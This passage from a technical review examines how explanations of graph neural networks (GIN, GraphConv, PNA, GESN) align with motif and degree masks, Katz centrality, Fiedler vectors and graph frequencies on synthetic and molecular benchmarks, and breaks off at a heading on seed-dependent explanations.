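The follow-up uses BA2grid, BA2Motif and GridHouse, the three datasets on which average degree also determines the label. Fontanesi and colleagues trained three convolutional architectures, GIN, GraphConv and Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation (PNA), with one to five layers each. They tried many combinations of learning rate, weight decay and layer width, and kept every configuration with a cross-validated accuracy above 90 per cent. GESN has only one layer, which they applied up to 50 times so that the node vectors could settle. They used CAM as the only explainer and averaged its AUROC against each mask over the configurations they kept.

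In each cell below, the first number is the average against the motif mask and the second is the average against the degree mask, which marks nodes with three or more links. The four-layer results follow the same pattern and are left out here.

| Dataset and network | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid, GIN | 0.79 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.75 |
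| BA2grid, GraphConv | 0.79 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.76 |
| BA2grid, PNA | 0.79 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 1.00 |
| BA2Motif, GIN | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.61 |
| BA2Motif, GraphConv | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.67 |
| BA2Motif, PNA | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.77 / 0.97 |
| GridHouse, GIN | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.79 |
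| GridHouse, GraphConv | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.80 |
| GridHouse, PNA | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 |

On all three datasets, GIN changes from degree to motif at two layers and GraphConv at three. PNA and GESN stay with degree at every depth. GESN has 0.80 / 1.00 on BA2grid, 0.78 / 1.00 on BA2Motif and 0.70 / 0.99 on GridHouse.

GraphConv probably favoured degree on BA2Motif in the first study because the selected model had two layers. Its scores there, 0.843 and 0.965, are almost exactly the table's averages for a two-layer GraphConv. The GIN selected for BA2grid, with scores of 0.954 and 0.822, also resembles a two-layer GIN. Some of the apparent difference between architectures may have been a difference in the depth that cross-validation selected.

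### What one layer can compute

All nodes in these datasets start with the same vector, so after one layer a node's vector, and therefore its CAM score, depends only on its degree. Whatever the weights, a node with two neighbours in a house motif gets the same score as a node with two neighbours in the tree, so the scores cannot match the motif mask perfectly.

The architecture alone does not force the scores to rise with degree. A one-layer network could rank nodes with two or three links above the hubs of the tree, which would match the motif mask better than a plain degree ranking does. The task rules this out. To classify a graph, the network adds up $s(d)$ over all nodes. If $s(d) = a + bd$, the total for a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges is $an + 2bm$, however the edges are arranged. If $s$ is curved, the total also depends on whether the random tree has one large hub or several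 small ones. On BA2Motif the two classes differ by a single edge in about 25, which leaves little room for that kind of noise. (Strictly, the argument applies to the difference between the two classes' logits, while CAM explains one logit at a time.)

The degree pattern at one layer therefore follows from the architecture and the need to be accurate. It would hardly be evidence of a preference for degree over motifs, because a one-layer network cannot learn a motif rule. Training only has to find the slope and the threshold. CAM is also most trustworthy at one layer, because a node's vector contains no information from beyond its own links.

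### How the overlap between the masks affects the scores

On BA2grid, ranking nodes purely by degree would give an AUROC of about 0.82 against the motif mask, not 0.5. That estimate relied on the distribution of degrees in a large BA tree. Krapivsky and Redner, in *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, derived this distribution by tracking how many nodes have $k$ links as the tree grows. A node joins this group when it had $k-1$ links and a new node attaches to it, and leaves the group when it gains another. In a large tree, the proportions settle at

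$$P(k) = \frac{4}{k(k+1)(k+2)}$$

which gives 2/3 for one link, 1/6 for two, 1/15 for three and 1/30 for four.

This report's own estimate for BA2Motif applies the same calculation, in which ties count half.

| Links of the motif node | Tree nodes with fewer links | Tree nodes with equally many | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1/15 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 9/10 | 1/30 | 0.92 |

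In a cycle graph, four motif nodes have two links and the one that connects to the tree has three, which gives an average of 0.77. In a house graph the average is 0.81, if the connecting edge is equally likely to start at any of the five nodes. The floor for the dataset is therefore about 0.79 or 0.80, close to the reported 0.78 for one-layer GIN and GraphConv. A tree of 20 nodes has slightly fewer end nodes than a large one, and the connecting edge also adds a link to one tree node. Accounting for both would lower the estimate by a few hundredths in total.

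The estimate assumes that scores rise with degree in both classes. If the ranking were reversed for cycle graphs, they would score 0.23 instead of 0.77. That is unlikely, because a reversal in one class would have pulled the average against the degree mask far below the reported 1.00.

PNA's motif scores on BA2Motif, 0.77 or 0.78 at every depth, are therefore what degree alone would produce, so they are not evidence that PNA partly recognises motifs.

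Because the motif and degree masks overlap, an explanation that tracks only the motif would also score above chance against the degree mask. If it gave every motif node one score and every tree node a lower one, its AUROC against the degree mask would, by the same arithmetic, be about 0.58 on BA2Motif and 0.72 on BA2grid. The explanations of five-layer GINs score 0.61 and 0.75, so they come close to ignoring degree except where it coincides with the motif.

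Compared with these baselines, the two-layer GINs on BA2Motif seem to fit the label "motif" only loosely. Their motif score of 0.83 is barely above the floor, while their degree score of 0.74 has fallen more than halfway towards 0.58. A mixture of networks with a pure degree pattern and networks with a pure motif pattern would not give these averages, because the motif score would require about a quarter of the networks to have switched and the degree score about 60 per cent. Some of these networks probably highlight only part of the motif, or follow a rule that neither mask describes. The method cannot show this because it always picks one of the two masks.

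### What further layers add

Fontanesi and colleagues say the shift fits the expected bias of convolutional networks, which capture simple structures such as degree in their first layers and more complex ones in later layers. They do not work out what the deeper networks compute, but a second layer could plausibly help.

After one layer, a node can record whether it has at least two neighbours. After two layers, it can record whether at least two of its neighbours passed that test, and each further layer can repeat the check on the previous result. Every node in a cycle, a house or a grid has at least two neighbours in the same motif, so it always passes. In the tree, the end nodes fail first, then the nodes with fewer than two passing neighbours, and so on inwards until the whole tree has failed. BA trees are shallow, so most of their nodes fail within a few layers.

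A network that worked this way would match the motif mask better with each layer, as GIN does on BA2Motif. But it would be locating the part of the graph that contains cycles, without recognising the house shape. To tell houses from five-node cycles, it would still have to count the links among the nodes that passed. The rising motif scores are consistent with both this rule and a detector for the exact shape.

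Two GraphConv layers can also perform the two-round check. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ as the activation function, the difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(d-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d-2)$ is 0 for an end node and 1 for any node with more links, and the second layer can add up these values over the neighbours. GraphConv's reliance on degree at two layers is therefore learned. GIN may learn the check sooner because each of its layers contains a small neural network, though Fontanesi and colleagues did not test this.

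The shift could come from CAM, because it reads the last layer, where information from neighbouring nodes has been mixed. In the five-node example, a second layer with fixed weights was enough to raise the match with the triangle mask from 0.83 to 1.00. However, mixing would not reliably favour motifs in a BA tree. With the same fixed weights, an end node attached to a seven-link hub scores 10 after two layers, while a node in a separate five-node cycle scores 9. PNA also passes information through up to five layers, and its explanations keep the degree pattern. Mixing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift, but some doubt remains because integrated gradients favoured degree for most of the convolutional networks in the first study, and the follow-up does not use that method.

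### Why PNA and GESN stay with degree

PNA differs from the other architectures in how it combines messages. Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets*, compute the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of a node's messages and multiply each of them by three scalers, which gives twelve results per layer. The scalers are

$$S(d,\alpha) = \left(\frac{\log(d+1)}{\delta}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \in \{0, 1, -1\}$$

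where $\delta$ is the average of $\log(d+1)$ over the training set. With $\alpha = 1$ the scaler amplifies the messages of well-connected nodes, with $\alpha = -1$ it weakens them, and with $\alpha = 0$ it leaves them alone. Corso and colleagues chose a logarithm because multiplying by the degree itself at every layer would make the effect grow exponentially with depth.

When all nodes start out identical, the other three statistics, like the mean, don't vary with degree, so only the scalers can make nodes' outputs differ. One-layer PNA therefore has to rely on degree, like any other one-layer network on these datasets.

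With more layers, PNA no longer has to rely on degree. Corso and colleagues prove that a mean combined with a suitable scaler can distinguish any two neighbourhoods of bounded size when the possible features are countable. Ordinary sum aggregation is a special case, since a sum is the mean multiplied by the degree. PNA's degree pattern at two to five layers is therefore learned rather than forced by the architecture. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute it to the scalers, which give PNA direct and easy access to degree. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) offers some indirect support. It adds a degree scaler after a network's normalisation step and finds it largely redundant in PNA, where aggregation already supplies the signal. This suggests that degree is available to PNA, but doesn't establish that its availability determines the rule PNA learns.

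One could test the explanation by removing PNA's scalers from every layer except the first, since removing them all would leave the nodes identical at every layer. One could also give GIN each node's degree as an input feature. If easy access to degree is what matters, the altered PNA should rely more on the motif as it gets deeper, and the altered GIN should rely on degree for longer.

In GESN, the cause is more likely to be contraction, which makes distant information fade. The repeated step is certain to be contractive if $\lVert W \rVert \lVert A \rVert < 1$, where $W$ holds the recurrent weights and $A$ is the adjacency matrix. A simplified version with one number per node, a positive weight $w$ and no activation function converges to

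$$h_v = 1 + w\,d_v + w^2 \sum_{u \in N_v} d_u + \dots$$

Each additional link of distance multiplies a term by another factor of $w$. In the five-node graph with $w = 0.1$, the terms shown give 1.36 for c, 1.25 for a and 1.24 for d. The extra link at c puts it 0.11 above a, while a and d differ by only 0.01 because of their different surroundings.

*Dynamic Graph Echo State Networks* (2021) describes the equivalent effect for sequences, where contraction gives the vectors a "suffix-based organization" that places sequences with the same recent history close together. In a graph, a node's immediate surroundings correspond to this recent history.

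Contraction makes the degree rule easy to learn but does not strictly force a GESN to learn it. A GESN has many units with different random weights, and its trained readout could in principle combine them to make use of the small differences. That would tend to require large readout weights, which the penalty in GESN's training discourages.

Fontanesi and colleagues report that GESN kept the degree pattern in all the settings they explored, but they deliberately limited the scale of $W$ to keep the network contractive. In *Leave Graphs Alone*, Tortorella and Micheli (2022) allowed scales up to 35 times the stability threshold and stopped iterating after 100 steps instead of waiting for convergence. On the two node classification tasks for which they plot the effect, accuracy improved markedly once the scale passed the threshold. The same change on BA2grid would give distant nodes more influence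 while leaving the recurrent weights untrained. If the motif pattern then appeared, GESN's preference for degree would be due to contraction rather than the lack of training.

### Weight norms in two-layer networks

Two-layer GINs can produce either pattern on BA2Motif, and which one they produce is related to the size of their weights. Fontanesi and colleagues measured the overall size of each network's learned weights by their 2-norm and plotted it against the two plausibility scores. The degree mask scored higher among networks with small norms, but the gap narrowed as the norm increased, and the motif mask eventually scored higher. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest that a two-layer network with small weights behaves more like a one-layer network, and they take the norm as an indicator of which local minimum training has reached.

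A known bound makes this plausible. For a standard graph convolutional network, Tortorella and Micheli cite the inequality

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_v^{(\ell)}}{\partial x_{v'}} \right\rVert \le \prod_{l=1}^{\ell} \lVert W^{(l)} \rVert \,(\hat{A}^{\ell})_{v,v'}$$

The left side measures how strongly the input of a node $v'$ can affect the vector of $v$ after $\ell$ layers. On the right, $\hat{A}$ is a normalised adjacency matrix and the $W^{(l)}$ are the layers' weights. If the product of the weight norms is small, nodes $\ell$ links away can have little influence. Large norms allow more influence but do not guarantee it, and GIN uses a different layer, so the bound only suggests a mechanism.

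The plot shows a correlation across networks that also differ in learning rate, weight decay and layer width, because they come from a search over those settings. A wider layer has more weights, which tends to raise the total norm, and more capacity to learn a complicated rule. Either width or the learning rate could affect both the norm and the pattern. The norm also cannot be the cause by itself. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and biases leading into a hidden layer by ten and dividing the weights leading out of it by ten changes the norm but leaves every prediction and every CAM score the same.

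One-layer GINs show no such shift, and the degree mask scores higher than the motif mask at every norm. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that training has little or no influence where the architecture favours degree. For one-layer networks this result was inevitable, because all their scores depend only on degree. The comparison is still a useful control, because it shows that large weights do not automatically push CAM scores towards the motif mask.

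A causal test would vary only a limit on the size of the second layer's weights, keeping the width, learning rate, starting weights and order of the training graphs fixed. After each training step, the experimenter would scale these weights down whenever they exceeded the limit, and would repeat the experiment from many different starting weights. Tortorella and Micheli propose similar constraints for trained networks, but to improve accuracy. If tight limits produced the degree pattern and loose limits the motif pattern, with equally high accuracy, the size of the weights would have a causal role. Testing the same networks on graphs where the two rules give different labels would show whether their predictions had changed along with their CAM scores.

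## Comparing explanations with centrality measures and graph frequencies

The motif and degree masks sort nodes into relevant and irrelevant, and a researcher has to know a valid label rule before drawing either mask. Some networks, such as the two-layer GINs on BA2Motif, match neither mask well. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Explanations of Deep Graph Networks Through Node Centrality and Connectivity*, instead compared importance scores with two graded quantities that a researcher can compute from the graph without a label rule. Katz centrality is high for well-connected nodes, and the Fiedler vector spreads the nodes along a line between two weakly connected parts of the graph.

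The same group then extended the comparison to a range of graph frequencies, which describe how sharply scores change between neighbouring nodes. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Bridging XAI and Spectral Analysis to Investigate the Inductive Biases of Deep Graph Networks* that networks with high-frequency explanations generalise by focusing on lower-order (local) connectivity, and networks with low-frequency explanations by recognising higher-order structures. On chemical benchmarks they found a continuum between the two.

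### Katz centrality and the Fiedler vector

Katz centrality dates from 1953, when Katz proposed it as an index of social status. A node's score depends on the scores of its neighbours:

$$k_v = 1 + \alpha \sum_{u \in N_v} k_u$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much a node gains from its neighbours. Written out, the score is $1 + \alpha d_v + \alpha^2 \sum_{u \in N_v} d_u + \dots$, where $d_v$ is the degree of $v$, so each further step away counts for less by a factor of $\alpha$. The sum converges if $\alpha$ is smaller than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix $A$. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.)

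Take two triangles and a single edge between them. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form the other, and the bridge runs from 3 to 4. By symmetry there are only two different Katz scores, $k_b$ at the bridge nodes and $k_o$ at the others. With $\alpha = 0.2$ they satisfy

$$k_b = 1 + 0.2\,(k_b + 2k_o), \qquad k_o = 1 + 0.2\,(k_o + k_b)$$

which gives 2.14 for the bridge nodes and 1.79 for the rest.

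The Fiedler vector comes from the graph Laplacian $L = D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of node degrees. For any assignment of numbers $f$ to the nodes,

$$f^\top L f = \sum_{(u,v)} (f_u - f_v)^2$$

with one term per edge. The result is small when neighbours have similar values. It is zero when all nodes of a connected graph have the same value, so the constant vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. The Fiedler vector is the eigenvector with the next smallest eigenvalue. Among all vectors of length 1 whose entries add up to zero, it changes least across the edges.

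On the two triangles, the Fiedler vector has the form $(a, a, b, -b, -a, -a)$. Applying $L$ at node 1 gives $a - b = \lambda a$, and applying it at node 3 gives $4b - 2a = \lambda b$. Combining these gives $\lambda^2 - 5\lambda + 2 = 0$, whose smaller root is 0.438.

| Node | Degree | Katz score | Fiedler value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.79 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.14 | −0.26 |
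| 5 and 6 | 2 | 1.79 | −0.46 |

The sign of a node's Fiedler value shows which triangle the node is in, and the magnitude is largest away from the bridge. Katz centrality is instead highest at the bridge nodes, and its scores are the same in both triangles.

### The comparison on synthetic graphs

In their summary of the group's experiments, Fontanesi and colleagues report that they trained each network with cross-validation and used CAM to compute an importance score for every node of every test graph. They then calculated the Pearson correlation of these scores with the graph's Katz scores and with its Fiedler values, and averaged each correlation over the graphs. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line, −1 means a falling line, and 0 means no linear relation. They took a higher correlation with Katz centrality as a sign of low-order structure,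 such as isolated nodes with a high degree, and a higher correlation with the Fiedler values as a sign of higher-order structure, such as a subgraph.

The explanations of recursive networks aligned better with Katz centrality, and those of convolutional networks with the Fiedler values. The summary omits the correlations, so it doesn't show how large the difference is. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks tend towards high-order structures and "recursive and contractive" networks towards low-order ones. The word "contractive" leaves open the possibility that contraction is a cause, but a comparison with GESN cannot separate its effect from that of recursion or untrained weights.

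PNA does not fit the division into families, because it is convolutional but the group had found that it always learned the degree rule. Depth also complicates the division, since one-layer GINs and GraphConvs must rely on degree in these datasets. A scale that places each trained network separately describes these results better than a division into two families.

The Fiedler comparison also needs a sign convention, because multiplying an eigenvector by −1 gives another valid eigenvector. Software may therefore return the Fiedler vector with either triangle positive. If the sign varies at random from graph to graph, correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 cancel out in the average. Averaging the absolute correlations prevents this but raises the chance level from 0 to about 0.16 for random scores on a graph with 25 nodes. Another option is to use the absolute Fiedler values, but on the two triangles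 these are 0.46, 0.46, 0.26, 0.26, 0.46 and 0.46, and their correlation with Katz centrality is exactly −1. It is unclear from the summary which convention the group used.

### Importance scores as a signal

The Fiedler vector is only one of the Laplacian's eigenvectors. *Analyzing Explanations of Deep Graph Networks Through Node Centrality and Connectivity* proposed, among other extensions, using the full spectrum. This approach treats the importance scores as a graph signal, with one number per node, and splits that signal into parts that vary at different rates across the edges.

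If the columns of a matrix $U$ are the eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of the Laplacian, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the graph Fourier transform of a signal $f$ is

$$\hat f = U^\top f$$

Each coefficient $\hat f_k = u_k^\top f$ measures how much of the signal lies along $u_k$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ serves as the frequency. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) writes out the identity that justifies the name:

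$$f^\top L f = \sum_k \lambda_k \hat f_k^{\,2}$$

Components with large eigenvalues therefore contribute more to the differences between neighbours. Dividing this quantity by the sum of squared deviations of $f$ from its mean gives the signal's average frequency, excluding the constant part.

The two triangles have frequencies 0, 0.438, 3 and 4.562, with three independent eigenvectors at frequency 3. Suppose the nodes of the first triangle are green and a network detects green triangles. Its scores might mark the whole triangle or only the corner next to the bridge. The table shows how the variation in these scores divides among the frequencies.

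| Scores for nodes 1 to 6 | At 0.438 | At 3 | At 4.562 | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz scores, or degrees | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Whole triangle: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 94% | 0% | 6% | 0.67 |
| One corner: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 8% | 40% | 52% | 3.60 |

The Fiedler column is closely related to the earlier comparison. Every eigenvector except the constant one has a mean of zero, so the squared Pearson correlation between a signal and an eigenvector equals that eigenvector's share of the signal's variation. The whole-triangle scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the Fiedler vector, which therefore accounts for 94% of their variation. The earlier comparison with the Fiedler vector already measured the lowest non-zero frequency, and the Fourier transform adds the others.

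### High frequencies, low frequencies and molecules

On synthetic benchmarks, Fontanesi and colleagues found that explanations aligned with Katz centrality at high frequencies and with the Fiedler vector at low ones. The shape of Barabási–Albert trees makes this pattern likely, because their hubs are surrounded by many end nodes and degree therefore changes abruptly from one node to the next. In the extreme case of a star with $k$ end nodes, the degree signal has a frequency of $k + 1$, the star's highest.

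A motif mask varies much less. If a signal is 1 on a set of $s$ nodes and 0 on the rest of an $n$-node graph, and $c$ edges leave the set, its average frequency is

$$\frac{c\,n}{s\,(n-s)}$$

A mask that evenly marks a five-node house attached to a 20-node tree by one edge has a frequency of $25/(5 \times 20)$, or 0.25. A network that marks the house evenly will therefore produce a low-frequency explanation, and one that adds up degrees will produce a high-frequency one. In these datasets, the frequency scale reproduces the contrast between the two masks and also covers explanations between them.

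However, the scale depends on the graphs as well as the network. Suppose a tree has two hubs of degree 3, one node of degree 2 and four end nodes. If the node of degree 2 sits between the hubs, the average frequency of the degree signal is 3.3. If the hubs are neighbours and the node of degree 2 sits between a hub and an end node, it is 2.6. A network that adds up degrees would give both trees the same output, and CAM would assign the same set of scores, but the explanation would have a lower average frequency in the second tree. The difference could be much larger in a graph whose well-connected nodes cluster together. Rewiring the test graphs while keeping every degree fixed would show how much of an explanation's frequency comes from the network.

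Fontanesi and colleagues report that, in the molecular datasets, the inductive biases of different networks lie on a continuum and correspond to sub-regions of the frequency spectrum. This goes further than the synthetic experiments, which had two known rules at opposite ends. Real molecules allow many rules, including partial ones, and having to choose between two masks would hide the differences among these rules.

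But atoms have features, and features weaken the link between frequency and connectivity. For example, a network can count the atoms of one element without message passing. In a chain of eight atoms, four of them of that element, its explanation marks those four wherever they are. The explanation's average frequency is 0.5 if the four atoms form one block at the end of the chain, and 3.5 if they alternate with the other atoms. The network uses the same rule in both molecules, and the rule involves no connectivity of any order. A low-frequency explanation of a molecule could therefore come from recognising a large structure or from counting atoms that happen to be neighbours.

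Something similar seems possible in OpenGraphXAI's charlie dataset, where a one-layer GIN could classify every molecule without detecting the larger arrangement of atoms in the mask. A useful control would be to compare the graph frequencies of each explanation with those of the atom types. If an explanation has the same frequencies as the element it marks, those frequencies are weak evidence of whether the network relies more on local or global connectivity.

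The quality of the scores matters here too, because a Fourier transform preserves all the information in an explanation, including its errors. Fontanesi's doctoral thesis, *Explainability in Deep Graph Networks* (2026), still lists uncertainty about how well explainers work in real-world settings among the obstacles to progress.

### From a correlation to a rule

Katz centrality, degree and the Fiedler vector are not independent. On the two triangles, the correlation between Katz and Fiedler values is exactly 0, because matching nodes in the two triangles have the same Katz value but Fiedler values of opposite sign. The two measures are not separated so cleanly on less symmetrical graphs. For example, the five-node graph from the first section is a triangle of a, b and c with a tail from c through d to e, and the correlation there is 0.76 when the Fiedler vector's sign is chosen to make the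 triangle positive.

| Scores for a, b, c, d, e | Correlation with Katz | Correlation with Fiedler |
|---|---|---|
| Degree: 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| CAM, two layers: 10, 10, 13, 9, 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Triangle mask: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Scores that mark only the triangle still correlate at 0.75 with Katz centrality, and pure degree scores correlate at 0.64 with the Fiedler vector. In this graph, the larger of an explanation's correlations with the two measures gives the right answer, but either correlation alone could easily mislead, and a small difference between them would mean little. It would help to report how much one measure adds once the other is known, along with the correlations for plain degree and the motif mask on the same graphs.

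Katz centrality is also not always a local measure. In a graph containing a ring and a separate star whose hub has seven links, a ring node has a score of $1/(1 - 2\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it scores higher than an end node of the star (1.25 against 1.18), at 0.2 the two tie at 1.67, and at 0.3 the end node scores higher (3.51 against 2.50), although it has one link and the ring node has two. As $\alpha$ approaches its limit, distant parts of the graph count for more, and the ranking approaches that of the adjacency matrix's leading eigenvector. Readers therefore need to know $\alpha$ to conclude anything definite about low-order structure from the phrase "aligned with Katz centrality".

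The connection is closer for GESN, because the simplified GESN of the previous section gives each node a single number, which is the node's Katz centrality with $\alpha$ equal to the recurrent weight $w$. CAM multiplies this number by a readout weight, so the correlation between its scores and Katz centrality is 1 or −1, even if the labels are assigned at random.

A real GESN is less constrained, and its trained readout can differ from Katz centrality, but much of the alignment may still come from the equations rather than the task. The alignment is therefore a plausible description of the architecture's bias, meaning a preference that exists before the network sees any data, but it is weaker evidence about which rule the trained network uses to label new graphs. Repeating the comparison with random readout weights would show how much training adds to the correlation.

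The convolutional result is more informative because the two-layer scores in the table come from fixed weights, without training, and still have a correlation above 0.999 with Katz centrality. Summing over neighbours produces something like Katz centrality by default. If a trained GIN aligns better with the Fiedler vector, training has probably moved it away from that default.

The Fiedler vector is an imperfect stand-in for a motif, though. The signal that separates the house from a 20-node tree has an average frequency of 0.25, as above, but cutting any edge of the tree also splits the graph in two. If an edge near the middle divides the 25 nodes into groups of 12 and 13, the corresponding signal has an average frequency of only 0.16. The Fiedler vector then tends to separate the two halves of the graph, with the house and much of the tree on the same side, so a perfect house detector would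 correlate with it only moderately.

The comparison is even less reliable on graphs with several motifs. A network that detects triangles should give all six nodes of the two-triangle graph the same high score, but the Pearson correlation is undefined when the scores do not vary. In GridHouse, graphs in the positive class contain both a grid and a house. If these sit at opposite ends of the graph, the Fiedler vector gives them opposite signs, while a network that has learned the rule should score both highly. The correlation between its scores and the Fiedler vector could then be close to zero, even though the network recognises the higher-order structure that the comparison is meant to detect.

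### The frequencies of an explanation and of a filter

The terms "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" have a separate meaning when they describe how a network processes its input. In signal processing, a filter multiplies the component at each frequency $\lambda$ by $g(\lambda)$, where $g$ is the filter's frequency response. A low-pass filter preserves smooth components, while a high-pass filter emphasises variation between neighbours. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) notes that message passing tends to act as a low-pass filter when built on the normalised adjacency matrix and as a high-pass filter when built on the Laplacian.

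Balcilar, Renton and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks in a Spectral Perspective*, objected that comparing GNNs by the Weisfeiler–Lehman test leaves out how they process signals. *Why Does Your Graph Neural Network Fail on Some Graphs?* (2025) credits them with showing that a frequency response can define many architectures, including ones that their designers had described only in terms of neighbours. It adds that researchers have done little principled work on generalisation from this spectral perspective.

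An explanation's frequencies do not show which filter produced it. In BA2grid, BA2Motif and GridHouse, all nodes start with the same value, so the input contains only frequency 0. A filter that depends only on the Laplacian can rescale this constant signal but cannot make it vary. The variation in the explanations must therefore come from the node degrees, which enter the computation when each node adds up its neighbours' values.

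The simplified GESN shows how far the two can diverge. On a ring, where every node has two neighbours, its frequency response is

$$g(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1 - 2w + w\lambda}$$

With $w = 0.2$, this falls from 1.67 at frequency 0 to 0.71 at frequency 4, so the network is a low-pass filter. On the two triangles, with identical features and the same weight, it produces the Katz scores from the first table, which vary only at frequency 3. A low-pass network can therefore have a high-frequency explanation.

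Activation functions add to the difficulty because they can introduce new frequencies. Applying ReLU to the Fiedler vector of the two triangles sets the second triangle's values to zero. This gives half the original vector plus half its absolute value, which has components at frequencies 0 and 3 as well as at 0.438. In *Graph Neural Networks Are More Than Filters*, Dong, Soga and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that nonlinear layers strongly affect how GNNs process frequencies, contrary to the common view that neighbourhood aggregation dominates. They built a benchmark to measure how well networks capture and use information at different frequencies. Such experiments vary the input signal, whereas the Pisa group's analysis measures the frequencies of the explanation for a given input. Low-frequency explanations therefore don't show whether a molecular network responds strongly to smooth patterns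 in the atoms' features.

### Doubts about the graph Fourier basis

In an ordinary Fourier transform, each frequency corresponds to a regular wave across the whole signal. In *Position*, a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo, Tang and colleagues question whether Laplacian eigenvectors behave like such waves on a graph. When they plotted the eigenvectors on a three-dimensional mesh of a horse, many did not look like waves across the whole shape. They argue that the success of spectral GNNs, which define their layers through graph frequencies, relies less on the graph Fourier basis than researchers had assumed.

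Even in small graphs, a gap in an explanation's spectrum may reflect a symmetry of the graph. On the two triangles, the vector that is 1 at node 1, −1 at node 2 and 0 everywhere else is an eigenvector with frequency 3, and it describes only the difference between those two nodes. In a Barabási–Albert tree, any two end nodes that share a hub give a similar vector with frequency 1. A message-passing network cannot distinguish those end nodes if they have the same features, so its explanation has no component along that vector, whatever rule the network has learned. The same happens with two chlorine atoms on one carbon atom, provided the bonds also have the same features.

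Repeated eigenvalues cause a further ambiguity. The two triangles have three independent eigenvectors with frequency 3, and different software may choose different ones. This choice can change how the share at frequency 3 is divided among the three eigenvectors, but not the total. Eigenvalues also differ from graph to graph, so averaging spectra over a dataset requires a rule for matching frequencies across graphs.

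The preprint *Spectral Graph Learning* (2026) makes the objection on historical grounds. It traces the graph Fourier transform through three successive generalisations and argues that they carried concepts from Fourier analysis into settings without the mathematical structures that had given those concepts meaning. It also notes that classical spectral graph theory concentrates on extreme eigenvalues and a few special families of graphs. This matters for the continuum of biases, which depends on what the middle frequencies mean. The Fiedler vector, at the bottom of the spectrum, has long been connected with dividing a graph in two, but frequencies in the middle have no comparable interpretation that holds for all graphs.

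*Position* (2026) argues for keeping the spectral view. It describes message passing and spectral GNNs as two aspects of the same thing, and attributes the fragmented understanding of what GNNs can do to the separation between the two research traditions. Even if the sceptics' objections hold, part of the analysis remains useful for studying explanations, because neither the sum of squared differences across edges nor the average frequency derived from it requires eigenvectors. Researchers can use these measures to establish that GESN's scores change more sharply between neighbours than a deep GIN's do. To connect an intermediate value with structures of a particular size, they would still have to plant structures of several known sizes in otherwise similar graphs and check whether the frequencies change with size.

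## Random-graph classification, where explanations change with the seed

Masks, correlations and graph frequencies all start from importance scores. If retraining a network or rerunning the explainer changes those scores, a single set cannot show what an architecture tends to rely on. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, examined this problem on random graphs with no characteristic motif. Their networks classified every graph correctly, but the node features that GNNExplainer marked as important changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the length of the node vectors and the random seed, which fixes a network's starting weights.

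### Two tasks without motifs

In one task, the networks classified graphs as Erdős–Rényi (ER) or Barabási–Albert (BA). An ER graph has a fixed number of randomly placed edges, so most nodes have close to the average number of edges, while a BA graph has a few hubs with many more. All the graphs had 300 nodes and $m = 3$. In a BA graph, $m$ is the number of edges each new node adds, so the average number of edges per node is close to 6.

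The other task used dk-random graphs, which are rewired copies of a real network. A higher level preserves more of the original structure.

| Level | What the rewiring preserves |
|---|---|
| 0k | The number of nodes and edges |
| 1k | Also the degree of every node |
| 2k | Also the number of edges between nodes of any two given degrees |

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov generated 100 graphs per level from each of four networks: US airports (500 nodes), human protein interactions (4,099), a web of trust among users of encryption software (10,680) and the Internet (20,906). For each network, they trained models to tell the three levels apart.

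Each node's four initial features were its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient and its core number. The clustering coefficient is the proportion of pairs of the node's neighbours that are linked to each other. The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a $k$-core, a maximal subgraph in which every node has at least $k$ links to other members.

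The architectures were GIN, the Graph Attention Network (GAT) and the Graph Convolutional Network (GCN), each with one to four layers. GCN scales down each neighbour's vector according to the degrees of the two nodes the edge joins, then adds up the results. Each model averaged the node vectors over the graph after every layer and passed all these averages together to the classifier. GNNExplainer's feature mask, averaged over a graph's nodes, gave one score per feature.

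### How the feature scores changed

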